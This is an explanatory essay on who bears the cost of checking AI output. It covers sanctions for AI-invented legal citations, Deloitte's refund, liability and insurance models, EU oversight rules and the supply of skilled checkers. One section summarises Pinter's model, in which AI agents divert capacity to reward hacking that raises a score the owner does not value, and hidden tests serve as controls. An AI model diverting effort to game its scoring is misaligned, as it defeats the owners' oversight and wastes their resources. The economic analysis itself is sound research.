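Courts can order a careless lawyer to pay for the time the other side lost, which deters her and compensates the people who checked her work. *Over $24K in Sanctions for Alleged AI Hallucinations in Case Against FIFA* (2025), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a court in Puerto Rico that found at least 55 defective citations and spent hours checking them. The lawyers who filed them denied using AI. ABA Journal reported that they had to pay several opposing firms $24,492 in legal fees, which works out to about $445 per defective citation.

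Other awards have been larger. A federal court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay $55,597 for the time defence lawyers spent on his misstatements of the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* mentions a Florida award of more than $85,000. These awards cover the opponents' hours but not the judge's, which taxpayers fund.

Some courts also expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. In a Minneapolis case described by ABA Journal, the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so, but did not sanction him. In a California case, the court awarded no money to the opposing lawyer, who had missed the fabricated citations. Denying such lawyers payment gives them a reason to check, which makes fabrications more likely to be caught. It also leaves them with part of a cost that the other side created.

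Proving that a case does not exist can take a while, because it means looking everywhere the case might be. AI-assisted filings may also contain more citations to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4 in complaints filed before ChatGPT. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase.

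Leniency for lawyers who admit their errors can save some of this effort. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often. These lawyers may differ in other ways, and perhaps their errors were smaller. If courts do reward candour, they slightly weaken the incentive to check, since a lawyer who gets caught can reduce the penalty by admitting the error. But an early admission spares everyone else hours of argument about whether the cited cases exist.

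### What the changing counts show

US entries rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, with another 668 in the first seven months of 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites the continued growth as evidence that sanctions have not solved the problem. But the counts would also rise if lawyers used AI for more briefs and checked them as carefully as ever.

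Better detection accounts for some of the growth. Charlotin's list was new in the spring of 2025, and people now send him cases. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, notes that it grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in the year to April 2026, but a new list grows partly because its author is still finding old cases. Opponents who have read about invented citations are also more likely to look for them.

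The worldwide quarterly count has since begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though that figure may rise because some recent decisions have probably not reached the list yet. Charlotin credits better AI for most of the decline and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, was written when the US count was about 955 and puts the rate at one documented case per 41,000 lawsuits. That rate includes only cases that were discovered, and many of the lawsuits involved no AI.

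Liu and colleagues' experiment fits poorly with Charlotin's explanation. The experiment gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 11 citations has about a 13% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lower rate and 53% at the higher. However, the newest model tested is now a year old, and the experiment did not cover the specialized research tools that many lawyers use.

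The count could fall even if lawyers check less, because AI may invent fewer cases. Suppose the share of AI drafts with an invented case drops from 10% to 2%, while the share of drafts that lawyers check drops from 80% to 20%. If every check works, faulty filings fall from 2% to 1.6% of AI-drafted filings. That is a decline of one-fifth, about as large as the one between the first and third quarters. To separate deterrence from better AI, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers draft with AI and how many of those they check, and court decisions record neither.

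Some US states are considering more explicit duties to check citations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. Lawyers could not plead ignorance under such rules, but the rules would change the incentive only if they also made detection more likely or penalties heavier.

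### When a firm already has a review policy

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-invented material in an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm had training requirements and detailed policies on AI, but its lawyers had not followed them, and a second review also missed the errors. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors (*Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*).

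The firm had a lot to lose, so it is hard to explain the case by weak penalties alone. An emergency motion leaves little time for review, and two rounds of review can each become less careful if people rely on the other to catch errors. This was a single failure at a firm that files a great many documents, which isn't enough to tell whether the policy usually works.

Judges have disagreed about whether the firm or the individual should pay. In May 2025, a special master in California ordered K&L Gates and a second firm to pay $31,100 but did not sanction the individual lawyers, calling the affair a "collective debacle", according to ABA Journal. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, a Delaware judge sanctioned an individual lawyer instead. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself,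 while the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, was not sanctioned. When the other side first pointed out the invented quotations, the plaintiffs' lawyers had filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

In another Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

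If a court penalizes only the lawyer for errors in a brief, she has a reason to check her work but can't give herself more time to do it. The firm sets budgets and deadlines, so penalizing the firm can change them. But if courts spare any firm that has a checking policy, firms have a reason to write one whether or not they budget time to follow it. A judge could instead ask how many hours the firm had allotted to checking the brief.

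### A refund to the Australian government

Clients can also recover money under a contract. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would repay the final instalment of its A$440,000 contract with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte's report contained references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

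The department published the report in July without noticing the errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found them and alerted the media. The department received the refund, although Rudge, an outsider, had checked the report for free. If he had not read the references, the firm would probably have kept its whole fee.

A refund also cannot exceed the fee. If the analyst's firm charges $1,500 for a memo, a full refund returns only 30% of the $5,000 loss. That is below the 37.5% needed at a 2% error rate, even if the client discovers every fault. A firm that repays only part of the fee has even less reason to check. To recover more than the fee, the client would have to claim damages and show what the errors cost it. This might have been difficult in Deloitte's case if its recommendations really would have been the same without the errors. Bad publicity may well have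 cost Deloitte more than the refund did.

### A model of who should be liable

Both the user and the company that made the AI can prevent faults, the company by making the AI more accurate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models the choices of both the user, called the AI operator, and the company, called the AI developer.

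The operator decides whether to go ahead with a risky project, such as a building with an AI-assisted design. Going ahead is worth V to him. With probability q the project is dangerous, in which case it does harm H to other people and he suffers a loss d that he cannot transfer to anyone else. De Chiara and colleagues call d his reputational concern, which includes any concern he has for the victims. If he does not go ahead, he gains nothing and harms nobody.

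The AI recommends for or against the project. With probability p it is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise its recommendation is a coin toss. The operator can pay k for a check that exposes an unreliable AI with probability m and never raises a false alarm. He sees the recommendation and the result of his check. Everyone knows the general accuracy of the technology, but only the developer knows how much it has spent on improving its own system.

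#### What each rule does to checking and accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. A liable operator bears every cost of going ahead, so his choices are also the best ones for everyone at the given accuracy. With these values, he abandons the project if the AI is reliable less than 14% of the time. He checks a favourable recommendation if reliability is between 14% and 89%, and follows it without checking if reliability is above 89%.

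If the developer is liable instead, the operator risks only his reputation when he follows the AI. His expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 even if the AI is useless, which is less than the 4 he gains, so he follows every favourable recommendation without checking.

The developer's incentives are the opposite. Buyers cannot see extra accuracy and won't pay more for it, so the developer spends nothing on improvement if the operator is liable. If the developer is liable, it invests until a further gain in accuracy would cost more than the compensation it avoids. The table shows three cases calculated from De Chiara and colleagues' formulas. Total value is the benefit of the projects minus harm, reputational loss and the cost of checking or investment.

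| Share of the time the AI is reliable, before investment | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same, after a liable developer invests | 63% | 76% | 89% |
| Total value if the operator is liable | 1.12 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Total value if the developer is liable | 0.99 | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Chance of harm if the operator is liable | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Chance of harm if the developer is liable | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |

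Operator liability is better when the AI is mediocre and checks are worth making. Once the AI is good enough, developer liability produces more value, even though harm is still more than twice as likely as under operator liability. The reason is that operators who find that their AI is unreliable abandon the project, and some of those projects were sound. The comparison assumes that victims are fully compensated. If money can't make up for some injuries, operator liability remains better at higher levels of AI quality than the table suggests.

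#### Reputation and public information

A strong reputational concern can substitute for liability. If d is 20 instead of 4, the operator checks a favourable recommendation whenever the AI is reliable between about 10% and 83% of the time, even though the developer would pay for the harm. Checking is then efficient between 25% and 96%. The operator therefore still checks too little when the AI is about 83% to 96% reliable. He also checks AI that is about 10% to 25% reliable, which he should not use at all.

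Concern for reputation can also make an AI user too cautious. When his reputation alone doesn't justify the effort of checking, he may avoid an AI that he would have used and checked if he had been liable. A developer that expects this has no reason to improve the AI, so greater concern for reputation can lead to less accurate AI.

The argument for developer liability depends heavily on buyers being unable to see how accurate each system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers could see this, operator liability alone would give both developers and operators the right incentives, because developers could charge more for better systems. Public tests such as Gray Swan's tracker give buyers some of this information, at least for the faults they measure.

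The model also assumes that every victim gets paid. Suppose the operator is liable but expects to pay for only part of the harm, because some victims never trace it to him. With the original values, he checks a favourable recommendation only if he expects to pay for at least 51% of the harm. Below that share, operator liability loses its main advantage, and the developer still has no reason to improve the AI.

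### Whether the human becomes a scapegoat

One objection to operator liability is that people are blamed for faults they could not have found, which is the legal version of Woods's responsibility-authority double bind.

De Chiara and colleagues' results partly support the objection. In their model, operator liability never does strictly better than developer liability if checks find too few unreliable outputs for what they cost. But a check does not have to be very good to be worthwhile. With their parameter values, a check that costs 0.2 is worthwhile at some level of AI accuracy if it finds more than about 11% of unreliable outputs. The threshold rises to about 56% if the check costs 1.

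The memo gives a similar limit. At a 2% error rate, an analyst who catches fewer than 30% of errors would not gain from a $30 check even if she bore the entire $5,000 loss. Liability would then cost her money without giving her a reason to check. It might still help by leading her to refuse work she cannot check, but she may be unable to refuse if her employer insists on AI.

The objection is weaker for invented citations, because a lawyer can usually discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, and she signed the filing. It is stronger for a clinician who has to accept or reject an AI's reading of a scan in less time than a careful look would take. In that situation, a fair rule would place at least part of the loss on the hospital that set the pace, or on the developer if no reasonable check would have found the fault.

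De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the operator checks, and the operator is liable otherwise. This protects careful operators, but it also leads them to check when there is no point, just to shift liability to the developer. The rule works only if a court can verify that the operator checked. Records of checking can easily be false, as when auditors sign off steps they haven't done.

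Developers can also use contracts to change who bears the loss. Some warn users that the AI makes mistakes and that they should verify its output, which may reduce the developer's liability. In 2023, Microsoft instead promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can reassure buyers that the developer will invest in avoiding the problem.

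### Human oversight under EU law

The EU AI Act requires human oversight before anyone has suffered a loss, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and marking exams, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. AI used to draft a market memo or a lawyer's brief would not normally count.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the result and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two people generally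 have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A regulator can ask who oversees the system and whether they have the training and authority to overrule it without first finding a faulty decision, so enforcement does not depend on someone discovering a fault and tracing it. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no required detection rate, so an employer could appoint a trained recruiter to oversee an AI and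 then give her 400 applications a day.

Other laws govern compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective products, meaning that a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It now counts software and AI as products. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as those of the analyst's client. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in a broad range of AI cases.

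### Insurance

Many consultants, lawyers and accountants carry professional-indemnity insurance, which pays clients' claims for mistakes in their work. A policy that doesn't mention AI will often cover an AI-assisted mistake like any other, because it insures the professional's work regardless of the tools used. If the insurer pays the whole claim and charges everyone the same premium, the firm loses its financial reason to check its work.

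Insurers can restore the incentive to check in several ways. The simplest is a deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. Suppose the consulting firm is liable for the full $5,000, every client claims, and the error rate is 2%. The firm skips the check if the deductible is $1,000, because it pays only 20% of the loss, but checks if the deductible is $2,000, because it then pays 40%.

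An insurer can also charge careful firms less. With the $1,000 deductible, the insurer expects to pay $80 per memo for a firm that doesn't check (2% × $4,000) and $16 for one that does. If it can verify the checks, it can take the $64 difference off the premium. The firm also saves $16 on deductibles, so it gains $80 from a $30 check, the same as if it had no insurance. But an insurer has no reason to reward a firm for preventing losses that clients never claim. If only 20% of faults lead to a claim, the two savings together fall to $16 and the firm stops checking.

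Few published figures show how AI use changes professional-indemnity premiums, so it is hard to say whether insurers reward checking in practice. Their exclusions are better documented. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover (the American name for professional indemnity). In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage.

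Other companies sell cover for AI faults. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than in an initial assessment. This kind of policy gives the insurer a reason to test the system. It gives less protection to a client whose faulty memo came from an AI with an expected error rate of 2%, if the AI performed as expected.

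An exclusion makes the firm bear the whole loss, which strengthens its incentive to check as long as it can pay. But a small practice with $200,000 in assets that causes a $2 million loss will pay at most a tenth of it, and the client bears the rest. An exclusion as broad as Berkley's also removes cover from a firm that uses AI, however carefully it checks the output. A firm that wants to keep its cover may therefore have a stronger reason to hide its use of AI than to check the output.

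## Competition between firms and the supply of skilled checkers

A firm that pays for checking competes with firms that may not. Whether it loses business to them depends mostly on whether clients can tell checked work from unchecked work before they buy.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two consulting firms share a market of 100 memos a month, and 2% of their AI drafts are faulty. A memo costs $90 to produce before any check. As in the earlier memo example, a $30 check finds 80% of the faults and each fault does $5,000 of damage, but here the firm bears the $500 share. An unchecked memo costs a firm $100 on average, including its share of the damage, and a checked one costs $122. Clients and others bear an average of another $90 of damage per unchecked memo and $18 per checked one.

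If both firms check or both skip checking, they split the market and make $20 on each memo. If only one checks and clients can't tell which, the firm that skips charges $130 to its rival's $142 and wins 80 of the 100 memos. If clients can tell, the firm that checks can charge $152 to its rival's $120 and still win 80 memos, because a check prevents $72 of damage that people outside the firm would otherwise bear. The table gives one firm's monthly profit.

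| | Checking hidden, rival checks | Checking hidden, rival skips | Checking visible, rival checks | Checking visible, rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 | $2,400 |
| Firm skips | $2,400 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 |

When checking is hidden, each firm earns more by skipping the check, whether or not its rival checks, so both skip. Each then makes $1,000, the same as when both checked. Each memo sells for $22 less but causes clients and others $72 more damage, leaving them $50 worse off. When checking is visible, each firm earns more by checking, whether or not its rival does.

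Visible quality helps only if the client bears enough of the damage. The careful firm has to charge at least $22 more, so a client will pay for the check only if it would otherwise bear at least 31% of the $72. If most of the damage falls on a bank or a hospital's patients, the client may knowingly buy the unchecked memo.

Undercutting can sometimes benefit clients. If only 0.5% of drafts are faulty, a $30 check prevents $20 of damage in total on average, so a firm that skips the check and lowers its price leaves its clients better off.

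### Automation costs and checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect buyers to pay extra for AI work with a trustworthy record of how it was made and who approved it. If such records are missing, they predict a "lemons market", in which cheap, unaudited work drives out careful work because buyers can't tell them apart.

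Their core model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the two costs are:

- Cost to automate = i/K
- Cost to verify = w × t/S

K is available computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w is the wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and people can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B.

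Verification costs $30 when the wage is $90 an hour, the outcome takes one hour to appear and the checker's experience level is 3. If the experience level falls to 1.5, the cost doubles to $60. If the experience level stays at 3 but the outcome takes ten hours to appear, the cost rises to $300. The two cut-offs divide work into four zones, shown here with invented examples.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
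|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year market forecast |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing an unusual machine | Pure tacit zone: choosing a successor to run a family firm |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of all tasks, and people can afford to verify half of those. Then 30% of all tasks are in the safe zone and 30% are in the runaway risk zone. If more computing power lets AI cheaply do every task, and people can still afford to verify half, each zone holds 50% of all tasks.

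Both verified and unverified work have grown in this example. In these equations, the verifiable share falls only if verification gets more expensive or budgets shrink, so more computing power alone never reduces it.

#### Why a firm would deploy work it hasn't verified

Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying unverified AI becomes privately rational. In their sketch of a firm's decision, it chooses its verification budget to make this sum as small as possible:

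spending on verification + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of AI work

Here ℓ is how much the firm pays for unverified failures, and τ measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. If ℓ is zero, everything after the plus sign disappears and the firm spends as little on verification as it can. The conclusion therefore depends on firms escaping the cost of their failures, and cheap AI alone is not enough to produce it.

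In this equation, more AI work gives the firm a stronger reason to verify, because it has more at stake. This result also assumes that verifying a given share of the work costs the same however much work there is. That is roughly true of automated tests, which a company writes once and runs on every program, but not of memos that someone has to read, because twice as many memos cost twice as much to check.

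*Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray's article from MIT's business school, reports the researchers' view that competitive pressure to deploy early leads some companies to use AI systems before people have fully checked them. The payoff table shows when that pressure is strong, but the equation for a single firm's budget does not include competitors.

### What the model takes for granted

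The equations support the claim that unverified work will grow if AI keeps getting cheaper, checking doesn't, and firms pay for little of the resulting harm. AI seems likely to keep getting cheaper for now. The condition that checking doesn't get cheaper is mostly an assumption, because computing power lowers the cost to automate in the equations but doesn't appear in the formula for the cost to verify.

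MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", but the paper itself allows that better tools can shorten the wait for a clear result and that training can make checkers more effective. If an AI linked every claim in the analyst's memo to the right passage, her check might take 5 minutes instead of 20 and cost $7.50 instead of $30. The paper also considers using AI to check other AI, which makes verification cheaper as computing power grows, but it assumes the two systems will tend to make the same mistakes.

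The formula for verification is also odd for many kinds of work because it makes the cost proportional to the time before the truth emerges. A claim that takes two years to prove wrong costs more than 17,000 times as much to verify as one that takes an hour. Catalini and colleagues reason that the checker remains responsible for the whole period, which makes sense for someone who guarantees an outcome, such as an insurer. But an analyst can compare a memo with its sources in 20 minutes, even if the client wouldn't discover an error for two years.

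The claim that checking limits economic growth depends largely on another assumption in the model, that AI work nobody can afford to verify adds nothing useful to output, even when it is right. In the two-firm example, however, 98% of unchecked memos are sound, and clients benefit from them. A model that counted those memos would still show harm from the faulty ones, but checking would no longer limit how much AI can contribute.

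Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they describe their extensions as sketches. One extension, which assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, shows why the treatment of wages matters. If doubling an expert's experience multiplies her wage by 2.8, each check costs about 41% more, even though she works twice as fast. Applied to the whole economy, the same formula would make checking cheaper as experience declines, the opposite of what the core model predicts. To avoid this, the model would need to specify how much a shortage of experts raises their pay.

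### When owners don't buy too little verification

Wages do adjust in the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. Firms combine labour with AI capacity, which an AI agent divides between useful work and "diversion". Diversion, such as reward hacking, raises a score that the firm's owner doesn't value.

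Verification here has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this subject. It means controls that reduce the agent's incentive to divert capacity, such as hidden tests, and doesn't require a person to read the finished work. Owners still face the familiar choice of whether to pay for these controls when some of the benefit goes to other firms.

#### The effect through wages

If a single firm verifies more, its AI does more useful work and the owner earns more. If all firms verify more, they want to hire more people to work alongside the AI. Labour supply is fixed in the model, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and since the AI's objective includes the firm's profit, the AI diverts somewhat more capacity than it would have at the old wage.

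Each owner ignores this effect because one firm is too small to change the wage, so she overestimates what verification will achieve once everyone else buys it too. The loss comes from the extra diversion, not from the higher wages, which move money from owners to workers.

The size of the effect can be calculated from Pinter's formulas and numerical example. At the margin, verification seems to raise the owner's income by 9.7% of output per unit, but output rises by only 9.1% per unit when all firms buy it. If nothing else mattered, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and everyone together would gain from a small, coordinated cut.

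#### The effect through common risk

Diversion can also harm other firms, for instance when an agent damages a system that many of them use. If total diversion is X, the probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ determines how quickly diversion raises the risk. An owner takes this probability into account when deciding how much to invest, but she treats it as something she can't change. She therefore ignores how her own verification makes everyone slightly safer. She also ignores a further benefit. When a common loss is less likely, firms expect to keep more of their profits, so agents have more reason to do useful work.

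In the numerical example, the common loss has a probability of about 4.3% and would destroy half of output. The benefits of lower risk that owners neglect are about four times as large as the wage effect, so on balance owners buy too little verification. The two would roughly cancel out if the probability were about 1%.

Pinter had no measurements of these risks, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected 12 sets of answers. The formulas imply that owners buy too little verification under 11 of those sets and about the right amount under the other. The answers are guesses, so they are weak evidence about real firms.

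#### Moving money from AI capacity to verification

Pinter reaches a firmer conclusion about how owners divide a fixed budget between AI capacity and verification. When an owner chooses the split that maximizes her own return, the last dollar spent on each earns the same, so moving a little money from one to the other costs her almost nothing.

In the example, firms can keep total spending the same by giving up 0.54 units of AI capacity for each extra unit of verification. Before any change in common risk, the capacity their agents divert falls by exactly as much as total capacity, so the amount of useful AI work stays the same.

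Because useful work doesn't increase, firms don't need more workers and wages don't rise. Higher wages would make the extra verification less valuable, as they do when firms add it to their existing capacity. Lower diversion also reduces the common risk, which benefits everyone and leads agents to do a little more useful work.

The result holds for small shifts, and only if agents already divert some capacity and this diversion creates a common risk. Without common risk, the shift produces no gain. Owners also have to coordinate the shift, since an owner who makes it alone gets almost none of the benefit from a safer economy. A subsidy for verification might not produce the same result, because owners could also change their total spending in response.

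### Who trains the next generation of checkers

Careful firms need people who can recognize bad work, and most of those people learned by doing the work themselves. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over entry-level tasks and leaves too few people with the experience to check it. In their model, experience changes each year by

time spent on routine work + time spent on simulated practice − d × current experience,

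where d is the share of experience that disappears each year as people retire or forget. Suppose routine work takes up 0.3 of people's time, there is no simulated practice and d is 0.1. Experience then settles at 0.3/0.1 = 3, the level at which a check in the earlier example cost $30.

If AI cuts routine work by half, experience gradually falls towards 1.5. The check costs about $37 after five years, $44 after ten and eventually $60. A firm that stopped hiring juniors would therefore get most of the savings long before it bore most of the cost.

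The formula leaves out what people learn from checking. In the model, an analyst who compares 1,000 memos with their sources gains no experience, although she would presumably learn which claims tend to be wrong. The later improvement among Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers suggests that such practice can help. If checking teaches people even part of what drafting does, experience will decline less than the model predicts.

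#### Why a firm may train too few people

Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year for work worth $50,000, so two years of training cost it $20,000. Her training then creates $60,000 of value over the following years, of which she gets $20,000 through higher pay. Because she may leave, the firm can expect to keep only $24,000, and the remaining $16,000 goes to rivals that hire her for less than she is worth to them. The firm still expects to gain $4,000 by training her.

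Now AI takes over much of her drafting, and her work as a junior is worth only $35,000 a year. Training her costs $50,000, which is still less than the $60,000 it creates. But she and the firm together receive only $44,000 of that, so no agreement between them can cover the cost, and the firm cuts the post. The other $16,000 would have gone to rivals. It is a training externality, here a benefit that the firm ignores because others receive it. Clients also lose, because her training would have meant fewer faulty memos.

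Cutting the post can also be the right decision. If AI reduced the value of her work to $25,000 a year, the $70,000 cost of training would exceed the total gain from it, before counting the benefit to clients.

In a middle case, training would be worth its cost to her and the firm combined, but the firm would provide it only if she accepted lower wages. If training cost $40,000, for example, she would have to give up at least $8,000 a year. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices who learn by working alongside experts and can pay for their training only with their labour. They have no savings and can't borrow, partly because a bank can't seize a borrower's knowledge if the loan isn't repaid. When AI makes their labour less valuable, they are less able to pay for training.

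Firms have always had reasons to train too few people, as *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) acknowledges. They trained some anyway, partly because trained workers can't always get paid their full value by changing jobs, and partly because juniors did useful work while they learned. AI removes some of that work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that having fewer experienced people would eventually make each check more expensive, even in fields where careful checking survives today.

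A shortage of experienced checkers could partly correct itself, because their pay would rise and more young people would accept low wages while they trained. But those people would still need years of practice.

### Entry-level jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to compare occupations exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. After adjustment for changes that affected a whole firm, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, and they remained when technology companies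 were excluded.

In an August 2026 revision with data through June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gap at 19%. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers, and no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy.

The 19% is the gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of these junior jobs that disappeared. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the least exposed. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less. The 11% fall matters more for the future supply of checkers. If the intake of experience stayed 11% lower indefinitely, the $30 check would cost about $31 after five years and eventually about $34, by the same formula as before.

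#### Other explanations

Murray's article mentions the 16% decline as an early sign of the problem, and Catalini told him that "the ladder is breaking". But other research leaves more doubt about whether AI caused the decline.

A general slowdown in hiring would affect young workers most. Every year, people who turn 26 leave the 22–25 group and new graduates replace them. If an occupation hired no graduates for a year, it would lose about a quarter of this group but hardly any of its 40-year-olds, even if AI played no part in the decision. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses research that makes this argument. It also describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors. Either AI or a slowdown could explain this finding,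 but a slowdown would explain the payroll gap only if it hit exposed occupations harder than others.

People can do many exposed jobs from home, so changes in remote work could also contribute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that their results held when they excluded jobs that can be done remotely. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that accounting for remote work made the apparent effect of AI much weaker in some settings.

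The timing is disputed too. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before the arrival of the technology that supposedly caused it. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to the business cycle and a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs.

Results from outside the United States are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites a study by Ando and colleagues of online job advertisements in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for exposed occupations declined relative to others, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. It also cites national studies from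 Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. The Danish and American studies don't contradict the payroll study, which also found no overall effect.

Fewer young Americans work in occupations exposed to AI, and AI has probably contributed, but nobody has established how much. The payroll gap has kept widening, which makes a brief hiring slump a less convincing explanation, though a long slump in these occupations could still account for part of the gap.

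None of this shows a shortage of experienced people yet. In May 2026, workers with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level US jobs, according to data from the job site Indeed cited in *The Capability Transfer*. A firm that needs a skilled checker today may have plenty of candidates, which would give it even less reason to train a beginner.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

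Employment figures are also weak evidence of what the remaining juniors learn. One young analyst may keep her job but spend her time forwarding AI drafts, while another may see more kinds of work than she would have without AI. To measure the effect on their ability to check work, researchers would have to test both kinds of analyst on work with known faults.

Experienced people could lose skill too, as the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests. But the decline in detection they found could also reflect a change in which patients had procedures without AI, or a heavier workload in the later period. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

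Even a clear result from such a study would apply only partly to the missing junior loop. Doctors who learned to find growths before AI arrived might recover the skill with some practice, but a trainee who always had AI might never have acquired it. Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues cite, is closer to the trainee's problem. Surgical residents got less practice in their normal training and had to learn essential skills informally.

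The MIT Sloan press release suggests that AI could also speed up training by letting people practise new skills and gain years of experience in months, but it cites no trial of this. Even in Catalini and colleagues' own model, simulated practice has a limit, because they argue that AI could take over any task that a simulation can reproduce perfectly.

A firm could more simply train a junior by having her write one memo in ten without AI and then compare it with the AI's draft. If she takes seven hours and earns about $30 an hour, each exercise costs the firm about $210, even though it already has a usable draft. She would learn what the AI tends to leave out, which is hard to learn from checking citations. But if she later moved to a rival, the rival would get a better checker without having paid for her practice.

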